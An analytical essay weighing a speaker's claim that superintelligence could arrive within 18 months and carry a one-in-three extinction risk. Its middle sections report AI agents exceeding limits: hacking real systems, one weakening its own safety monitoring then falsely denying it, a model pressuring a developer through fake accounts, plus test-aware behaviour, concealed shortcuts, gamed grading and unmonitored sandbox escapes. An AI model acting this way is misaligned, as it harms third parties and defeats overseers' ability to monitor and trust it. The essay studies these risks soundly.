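dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests something in between. METR's chart also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its most capable line of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. That would still be a considerable acceleration, and AI could be responsible for much of it.

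Outsiders will struggle to choose between these explanations. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors go faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration and, as Mowshowitz points out, its analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for Turner's window because it bears directly on whether the loop will grow, but the public has to take it on trust.

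### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI doing research could plausibly be the cause.

In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the factor-of-two threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

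In the first filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models". This was a legitimate way to meet the threshold, which allows for expected progress. But it makes the statement a forecast, which adds little to METR's findings as evidence of how fast Anthropic is progressing today. The company was also days away from selling shares to investors, who like fast progress but can sue over a misleading filing.

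### OpenAI's loss curve

A second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next, then the loss over $N$ of them is

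$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right continuation rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and by about 17 per cent a year after it.

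There is a more ordinary explanation for the sevenfold acceleration than an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes this to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for about two years. An OpenAI executive described the model that ended this stall, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve comes from a backlog of human work and unused computing power, and the curve should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. This seems a better default explanation than an intelligence explosion because it also accounts for the years of little improvement.

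The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible because the sample of unseen text was small.

Loss also doesn't capture reinforcement learning, which now matters a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026) stressed the same limitation when he published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

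Loss can also improve faster than capability. OpenAI's loss has broken its trend, while two broader capability indexes have so far stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's hypothesis, offered on 5 December, is that models differ in how well they use extra output. Whatever the explanation, the loss curve is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly in 2026, but not that its models are becoming more capable seven times as fast.

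Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Such a burst would be a much clearer sign of the loop than anything in the curve so far.

### Mathematics and paid work

AI has improved most dramatically in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them, a remarkably high rate for new mathematics.

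In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. The previous record was four in a whole year. In November, AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only recombine what people already know. They also matter for the loop, because better training methods often depend on mathematics. However, mathematics suits AI unusually well. The problems are already precisely stated and a computer can often check the proofs, so a model can practise mathematics much as earlier programs practised Go. By contrast, a manager who reorganizes a company may not know for years, if ever, whether it was a good idea.

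The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

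At that speed, AI could match professionals on most of these projects well before April 2028. But the best model tested still falls short of one ordinary freelancer on almost six projects in ten. Even a score of 100 per cent would only show that AI was as good as the people who did the original work. Superintelligence would have to be far better than the best of them, which the index can't measure.

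Revenue is a rougher measure of usefulness, but it doesn't depend on benchmark scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd shows that combined growth could speed up like this even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's did. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total.

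### What the measurements leave out

Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks with clear instructions and a result that somebody can grade, and METR limits its conclusion to such tasks. In AI research, people still have to decide which questions are worth asking and when to give up on an approach. If AI stays mediocre at these decisions, speeding up everything else will help only up to a limit, like the one in the last row of the table. But AI might get better at them, because models could learn to choose good experiments from the records of thousands of past ones, which AI companies have.

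Reliability is another gap. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time, unless it notices and corrects its own errors. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish at a given success rate. One contributor to the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a post about these measurements, thought it odd that the figures for 50 per cent and 80 per cent success had recently moved apart after previously rising together. The latest 50 per cent figures may be noisy, or models may be learning to do long tasks sometimes before they can do them reliably. An AI that sometimes has brilliant ideas could still be very useful for research, where a failed attempt often does little harm, but it would be much less useful for running a hospital.

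Physical tasks matter less for the date than people often assume, because the usual definition of superintelligence covers only intellectual work. A system could qualify without being able to do physical tasks at all. They matter much more for Alexander's highest level, because factories take time to build and cells take time to grow. He also points out that new technology usually comes from many people tinkering with the previous generation of it. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, a century of progress could not happen in one year, however intelligent the system.

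The time it takes to train and test large models may be the most serious constraint on Turner's window. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate three to four months for the biggest training runs, and five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. At that pace, OpenAI has time for only about three more generations between December 2026 and the end of April 2028. If each generation took a quarter less time than the one before, as in the first row of the table, OpenAI would have time for about five.

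Nobody knows whether three or five model generations would be enough. Recent generations have brought large gains, but superintelligence by April 2028 probably requires either a few unusually large ones or a lot of progress between the big training runs. Alexander also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028, which could slow the loop.

### Which way forecasters have erred

Sceptics of the 12-to-18-month window have reason to worry, because scepticism about AI has a bad recent record. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everybody had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, missed by the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026,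 but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. AI experts were more accurate but also expected too little.

Todd acknowledges that he underestimated progress too. Although he was more bullish than most, he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent in September. According to Mowshowitz, METR similarly underestimated research acceleration, and he was surprised that its team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up.

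This is a good reason to distrust long forecasts based mainly on a feeling that things usually take longer. Hassabis's forecast of five to eight years and Alexander's median of 2034 could both be too late, and Alexander gave his numbers before METR published its findings.

The forecasting record that Todd scored is a weaker reason to believe in superintelligence by April 2028, because those forecasts were about things people can count, such as benchmark results and revenue. Superintelligence is a much bigger change than a higher benchmark score, and nobody has a record of predicting it. Todd also found that one group, the leaders of AI companies, had been slightly too optimistic. Altman is one of them, and his date is the closest to Turner's.

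It now seems quite possible that AI will be doing most of the research at a leading company by April 2028. Superintelligence by then seems considerably less likely than not, because AI would also have to use that research to improve itself quickly, with only months left to do so. An estimate of one in ten does not seem unreasonable, and that is high enough to justify Turner's use of "could".

### What to watch for before April 2028

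AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's chart. If the loop is compounding, AECI should be rising much faster by autumn 2027. If the rate is still about 29, nostalgebraist's explanation, that reasoning training produced a single gain, will look much more plausible. The index may stop being useful before then because models are nearing the top scores on many of its benchmarks, so it would help if METR repeated its investigation with the same access and fewer redactions.

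The gap between model generations is easier for outsiders to follow. A fall from five or six months to two would suggest that experiments and training runs are not slowing the loop. OpenAI's loss curve should stay steep through 2027 if AI is now finding better training methods, and flatten if gw is right about the backlog.

Todd's extrapolation provides an intermediate date for checking progress. If Claude isn't leading Anthropic's research by the summer or autumn of 2027, the 12-to-18-month window will be very hard to meet. A company would provide strong evidence in Turner's favour if it showed that a project run entirely by AI had produced a better training method than the company's best human researchers could, and that the next model had then done the same much faster.

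One test of superintelligence would be whether AI can consistently beat leading experts across many fields at work where nobody has written down the question, such as choosing a research programme or turning round a failing business. The results of work like this take time to appear, so people might still be arguing in April 2028 about whether a system qualifies. Even so, success at it would be better evidence than more solved mathematics problems, which would add little now.

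A company might have a superintelligent system before anyone outside knows about it. METR's data on Anthropic included models that staff were using before the public had heard of them. If 18 months pass without an announcement, that will be fairly good evidence that superintelligence hasn't arrived, but outsiders may need several more months to be sure.

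## Can developers tell what their systems will do?

Turner argued in New Delhi that developers do not fully understand their own systems, that a model may behave differently when someone is monitoring it, and that people should be wary of AI systems that check other AI systems. These claims matter to the extinction argument because a company that could reliably recognize a hostile system would have a chance to stop it in time. AI companies and outside testers published a lot of evidence on all three claims in 2026.

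### How developers check a model

Developers audit a model before release, monitor it in use, and investigate when something goes wrong. *Loss of Oversight* divides the work this way, based partly on 25 interviews with experts. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues wrote it for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release.

The oldest method is behavioural testing. Testers give the model a task, sometimes with a temptation to cheat or break a rule, and record what it does. They can only test situations they have thought of.

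Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended checking this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that some misbehaviour would still go undetected, and that the way developers build and train later models could make the method less effective.

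A third option is to examine the model's internals, as Amodei recommends. This has the advantage of not relying on what the model writes about itself, but AISI says that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Finally, a monitor can watch the model while it works and raise an alarm or block an action. It may see the model's actions, its reasoning or both. The monitor is now typically another leading AI model, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

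None of these methods lets a developer predict everything a model will do. UK AISI states that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Turner's first claim is correct in this sense. But an employer can't predict everything an employee will do either. It matters more whether the checks catch dangerous behaviour before it does serious harm.

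### The incidents of 2026

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident completely unacceptable.

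The attack on Hugging Face was larger. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. He thinks Anthropic has avoided anything so severe partly through luck. METR investigated the attack, and its president, Chris Painter, testified about it to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, at a hearing titled "Rogue AI". He told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

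Other companies had incidents too. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

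That mistake makes the four cases hard to interpret. A person who breaks into a computer during what they believe is an exercise hasn't shown that they want to commit a crime. Anthropic relied heavily on this point at first. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, recalls that Anthropic told Congress the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from that claim. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

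The excuse is weaker for an incident at AISI, where testers had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

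Nine runs in 43 is about a fifth, which is high, but it isn't the rate at which Claude misbehaves for ordinary customers. AISI was testing how well the model could attack computers, and had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. Anthropic's first search for such incidents found three in roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests. The rate depends heavily on the setting, though these two figures aren't comparable because many of the runs Anthropic searched may never have had a working internet connection.

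On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their work. The company also said it had no satisfying explanation.

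These two cases are better evidence for Turner's first claim than the hacking. OpenAI built the agents and could study what they had done, but it still couldn't explain why they did it. Eagerness also explains a false denial less well than it explains an unauthorized shortcut, although a model can make a false statement about its own actions without planning to deceive.

The incidents show that agents from several leading companies sometimes pursue a task in ways their operators would not have approved, which is close to what Turner meant by comparing agents to gig workers. None of the incidents shows an AI system pursuing its own aim across tasks or trying to gain lasting control of anything, and the extinction argument depends on a system that does both.

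### Behaving differently under observation

Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests of this kind. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about why the newer models did better. The improvement could come from better training or from models noticing that they are being tested.

The disagreement matters because the two explanations fit the same test results. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model would misbehave badly in real use. Suppose also that a good model always passes the company's tests, while a bad one that doesn't notice them fails nine times out of ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is bad falls to about 1 per cent:

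$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.011$$

Now suppose that a bad model notices the tests 80 per cent of the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It then passes 82 per cent of the time, and a pass only lowers the chance that the model is bad from 10 per cent to about 8:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.82}{0.1 \times 0.82 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.084$$

These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. A company could run thousands more tests of the same kind and learn very little, because the model would detect most of those too.

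AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. Companies now treat this as a standard problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers whether the model recognizes tests and whether it underperforms on purpose in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where deliberate underperformance could hide dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists, as one limit of its argument, that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

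Turner's second claim is true, but nobody has shown how much this distorts the results. It can also make a model look worse. A model that thinks it is in a simulation might attack a system that it would leave alone if it knew the owners were real. This could explain some of Claude's behaviour in the four misconfigured tests. If so, Claude would behave better in ordinary use than it did in those tests.

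The best way to settle the question is to look at how models behave in real use. If new models misbehave as rarely with customers as they do in tests, Anthropic's explanation is probably right. But the comparison works only if the company's monitoring is good enough to detect misbehaviour in real use.

### Visible reasoning as a warning

In the past two years, visible reasoning has been one of the most useful sources of evidence about what a model is trying to do. It can become less useful because a model may be able to reason through a task without writing the steps down, or may leave the important part out of what it writes.

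Google accidentally produced the second problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, such as getting a good score without properly doing the task. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Training therefore discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts, but not necessarily from taking them. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

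A developer who saw only the first figure would have thought the penalty was working well. The reward favoured one kind of text over another, as one would expect from Turner's 2022 essay on reward, and this could happen without the model deciding to hide its thoughts. For this reason, Google avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, and it caught the mistake. Companies under pressure to make their models' reasoning look tidy could introduce such a penalty deliberately.

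Avoiding such penalties doesn't solve the first problem, which is growing as models improve. AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, and measured difficulty by how long a strong student in mathematics competitions would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best model they had tested before it.

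This weakens one of the main reasons for trusting visible reasoning. If a model can do hard things only by writing out the steps, anyone reading the text has a good chance of spotting a complicated plan. The more it can do without writing, the more complicated a hidden plan could be. But a competition problem is tidier than a plan to deceive a company, so the jump from six minutes to 40 doesn't mean hidden plotting has become nearly seven times easier.

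AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute limited this finding to models that were explicitly instructed. It gave no figure for how often models leave things out without being told to, which is the case that matters most for Turner's argument.

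The technical paper behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion by studying which parts of training cause the change. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how much a model can do without visible reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. It reports that better text prediction and some changes to a model's design improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more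 intelligent.

All these causes are things companies do to make models better, so a company that wanted to preserve visible reasoning might have to accept a model that is less capable or costs more to run. If OpenAI's researchers are right that better text prediction is one of the causes, the recent steep fall in the prediction loss of the company's models suggests that visible reasoning could lose much of its value within a few model generations.

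Reviewing AI systems' work is still valuable today. According to Rein, current systems seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from reviewers, and the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and computer logs. That evidence was a large part of how people noticed the incidents.

### AI systems as monitors

Turner's third claim is about AI systems that check other AI systems. The main argument for using them is that there is too much material for people to check. After finding its fourth security incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need more than 75 years of full-time work. People can still read the small number of cases that a monitor flags.

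The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is mildly reassuring evidence that the search worked, but four is a very small test, and an incident that Claude tends to overlook would be missing from both the search results and the list used to check them. The first search, which also relied on an AI agent, missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found it only while preparing records to share with METR.

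Monitors can also act quickly. Rein links to an OpenAI report on an agent that had reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started looking at the case three minutes later. The run still continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The delay did little harm here, but a more capable agent could do a great deal in that time.

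In a more severe test of monitors, AISI instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. DERWENT, AISI's code name for an unnamed developer's model, succeeded in 32 per cent of its attempts.

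Several details make the 45 per cent figure less alarming. It excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of its runs across all the tests. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six there. AISI had also tested a pre-release version with safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Still, the rate had roughly tripled. AISI considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

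Another danger is that the model might interfere with the monitor, as in OpenAI's October cases. Google built tests meant to induce Gemini 4 Argon to sabotage safety monitoring, and according to Dragan and Popa it did not do so. In rare cases during training, however, it did try to game Google's grading of its work.

This is evidence in favour of alignment training. If capable models naturally tended to attack whatever was watching them, tests built to tempt them would probably show it. But as with any behavioural test, a model may have behaved well because it recognized the test. A model that games its grading also has at least some tendency to put a good score ahead of what its developers want.

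Adding more monitors helps less when they miss the same actions. Two monitors that each miss one dangerous action in ten will both miss only one in 100 if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if they have the same blind spots. Their mistakes probably overlap a lot, for the reason Amodei gave about rival AI systems. Rein's more practical proposal is for companies to protect the systems that record what an AI does as carefully as they protect their most important security software, and to treat everything the AI writes as possibly untrustworthy.

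Some safeguards fail for more mundane reasons than a clever AI getting past them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse.

Turner is therefore only partly right about AI monitors. They catch a lot of bad behaviour that people would never have time to find, so removing them would make matters worse. But they are a weak safeguard on their own, and they seem to be getting weaker against the newest models.

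### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic combined these kinds of evidence in its 186-page August risk report and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious damage without anyone noticing, and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It also considers its models very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. If a model did have such a fault, Anthropic says safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This wording is noticeably less confident than its wording about safeguards against faults that it knows about or that appear only in certain situations.

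METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

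It makes sense to give capabilities the most weight, because if a model can't carry out a long, complicated attack without making a mistake that people notice, the risk is low even if its aims are bad and its monitors are mediocre. Testers can also get fairly direct evidence of ability by giving the model difficult tasks. A model might fail on purpose, but it would have to do so consistently across many tests while still working well for everyone else.

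The evidence for good aims is less direct, because developers mostly infer them from good behaviour, and a model with bad aims might also behave well in tests. METR also had reason to doubt the safeguards, because Anthropic showed it examples, missing from the public report, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the company's checks. The review is therefore the judgement of competent outsiders about one company's argument, made without independent tests of the models.

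Even so, the review counts against the most alarming reading of the 2026 incidents. METR had studied the Hugging Face attack in detail and still said that Anthropic's models were not close to causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that current AI systems could kill everyone next month has to explain why METR missed the danger.

### From present models to superintelligence

METR's main reason for reassurance is that AI systems have limited capabilities, which would not be true of a superintelligence. Some other good news from 2026 also reflects a lack of skill, including Rein's observation that AI systems are bad at covering their tracks and the finding that monitors caught nearly all the most complicated escapes. These limits make today's models safer, but they are likely to change as models improve. Anthropic warns that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

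Evidence about what models are inclined to do could last longer. Gemini 4 Argon did not interfere with the monitoring, Mythos 5.2 usually refused to try to escape, and newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5. If training reliably produces these tendencies, companies may be able to build on them. But this evidence is also the most vulnerable to the objection that the models noticed they were being tested. Even a genuine tendency might not persist after much more reinforcement learning or in a situation that no earlier model had faced.

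Hacking incidents don't necessarily show that a superintelligence would try to take over, any more than clean tests show it would be safe. Some of the incidents may have happened because the agents misjudged what their operators wanted or didn't realize they were dealing with real people. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes of that kind.

The evidence shows that companies are releasing more capable models while some of their best ways of checking those models are getting worse. If superintelligence arrived as soon as Turner said it could, companies would probably have to rely on methods they already know are inadequate. With 10 or 20 years, they might develop better ones. The timing he warned about therefore matters more to the risk than any single incident.

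A successful blind test of interpretability would be a good reason to lower the estimate of risk. One team would secretly train some models to have harmful aims and others to be harmless, and a second team would try to tell which were which by examining the models' internals. The result would be much more persuasive if the second team were almost always right, if outsiders ran the test, and if the method kept working on models considerably more capable than those it was developed on. Anthropic already draws on its experience with deliberately flawed training, but it concludes only that an undiscovered severe fault is "somewhat unlikely".

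Pessimists should also worry less if new models behaved just as well when researchers had good evidence that the models did not recognize a test. That would largely settle the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. The result would be even more reassuring if it held for several generations of models while capabilities grew quickly.

The optimists should worry most if someone discovers a model that pursued the same hidden aim across many separate tasks, except when it recognized a test. Nobody has reported such a model. They should also worry if a company discovers a serious incident months later and only by accident, after an agent had altered the records, or if a company fixes a fault and the next model passes every test for it but still shows the fault in real use.

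Neither side should change its mind much over another clean result from a test the model could recognize, or another break-in during a badly configured security exercise.

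## What a one-in-three estimate means

Turner's one in three is a subjective probability with a practical meaning. Someone who gives an event that probability should be equally happy with a ticket that pays out if the event happens and one that pays the same amount if a die lands on one or two.

A sceptic can bet against human extinction by paying the other side up front, since nobody could collect after an extinction. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. If Turner took a similar bet at his own odds, the fair repayment in October 2036, ignoring interest, would be $150 for every $100 he received, because he sees only a two-in-three chance that he will be alive to repay it.

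A weather forecaster who gives a one-in-three chance of rain hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about a third of those days. Turner's estimate covers a single event, and nobody could check it after an extinction. If people are still alive in October 2036, that will be weak evidence against the estimate. Turner gave survival a 67 per cent chance, and a sceptic who put extinction at 1 per cent would have given it 99 per cent, so survival would shift the odds between them by a factor of about 1.5 in the sceptic's favour.

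### "It depends on what we do next"

Turner may have meant his figure to apply only if companies carry on as they are. But someone who gives a single number for the next ten years has usually averaged over the things people might do, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

$$P(\text{extinction})=\sum_i P(\text{policy}_i)\times P(\text{extinction}\mid\text{policy}_i)$$

Suppose Turner sees a 75 per cent chance that the leading companies carry on, with a 40 per cent risk of extinction, and a 25 per cent chance that they slow down, with a 12 per cent risk. The average is 33 per cent. His estimate would also be 33 per cent if he thought the risk was the same whether or not they slowed down. A minister in the audience deciding whether to support a slowdown would need to know the difference between the two risks, which is 28 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second. Turner doesn't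 appear to have given the two risks separately.

He gave the figure while asking for a slowdown, so it is also partly an appeal. If his talk had raised the chance of a slowdown from 25 to 50 per cent, the average in this example would fall to 26 per cent, even though he would have learned nothing new about AI. If nothing bad happens, a person who gives a warning like this can say that people listened, an excuse most forecasters lack. Whether that excuse is fair depends on what companies did. If they raced ahead until 2036 and everyone survived, he should be judged on the 40 per cent estimate for that case, not the average.

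### Spreading the risk over ten years

If the risk were the same every year, a one-in-three chance over ten years would be about 4 per cent a year:

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{1/10}\approx 0.04$$

A constant annual risk is useful for comparing estimates that cover different periods, but it fits Turner's fear badly. A risk of 4 per cent a year would suit something like a large earthquake, which is about as likely this year as next. Turner is worried about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, so nearly all of the risk has to fall after it arrives. If it arrived in April 2028, at the end of his 12-to-18-month window, eight and a half years would remain and the risk would have to be 4.7 per cent a year. If it arrived in October 2034, the risk would have to be 18 per cent in each of the last two years.

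Even that probably spreads the risk too smoothly over time. A superintelligence might take control within months, or its developers might get its aims right and face much less danger afterwards. The timing of the risk affects how reassuring survival should be. Under a constant risk, every year of survival is mildly reassuring. If the danger starts with superintelligence, surviving 2027 without it should hardly change Turner's mind, but surviving several years with it should change his mind a lot.

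### Which assumption matters most

Turner has published no calculation, but it is easy to invent one that gives nearly his answer. Say there is a 0.9 chance of superintelligence by October 2036, a 0.6 chance that it leads to an AI takeover in that time, and a 0.6 chance that a takeover kills everyone before the ten years are up:

$$0.9\times 0.6\times 0.6\approx 0.32$$

Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, so the number that matters most is the one reasonable people disagree about most. Each row below changes one number from a low to a high value and keeps the other two at their original values. The low and high values are rough guesses at what informed people might say.

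| Number that changes | Low value | Extinction risk | High value | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by October 2036 | 0.4 | 14% | 0.95 | 34% |
| Takeover, given superintelligence | 0.05 | 3% | 0.9 | 49% |
| Everyone dead in time, given takeover | 0.1 | 5% | 0.95 | 51% |

With all three low values the risk is 0.2 per cent, and with all three high values it is 81 per cent. The chance of takeover and the chance that a takeover kills everyone within the ten years each move the result by about 46 percentage points. The date of superintelligence moves it less, though it gets a lot of attention. Someone who is sure superintelligence is coming but thinks takeover very unlikely gets a risk of about 3 per cent. The behaviour of today's models can't narrow the range for takeover much, since none of them has tried to gain lasting control of anything.

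The 0.6 in the last step looks too high as the probability that a takeover would cause human extinction by 2036, because killing every human would be very hard. Lowering it to 0.3 reduces the total to 16 per cent.

The steps also affect one another. If superintelligence comes in 2028, developers have less time to prepare, which makes takeover more likely, and there is more time for everyone to die before 2036. If it comes in 2035, the probability of that last step should be much smaller. Anyone who changes the date should therefore change the other estimates too.

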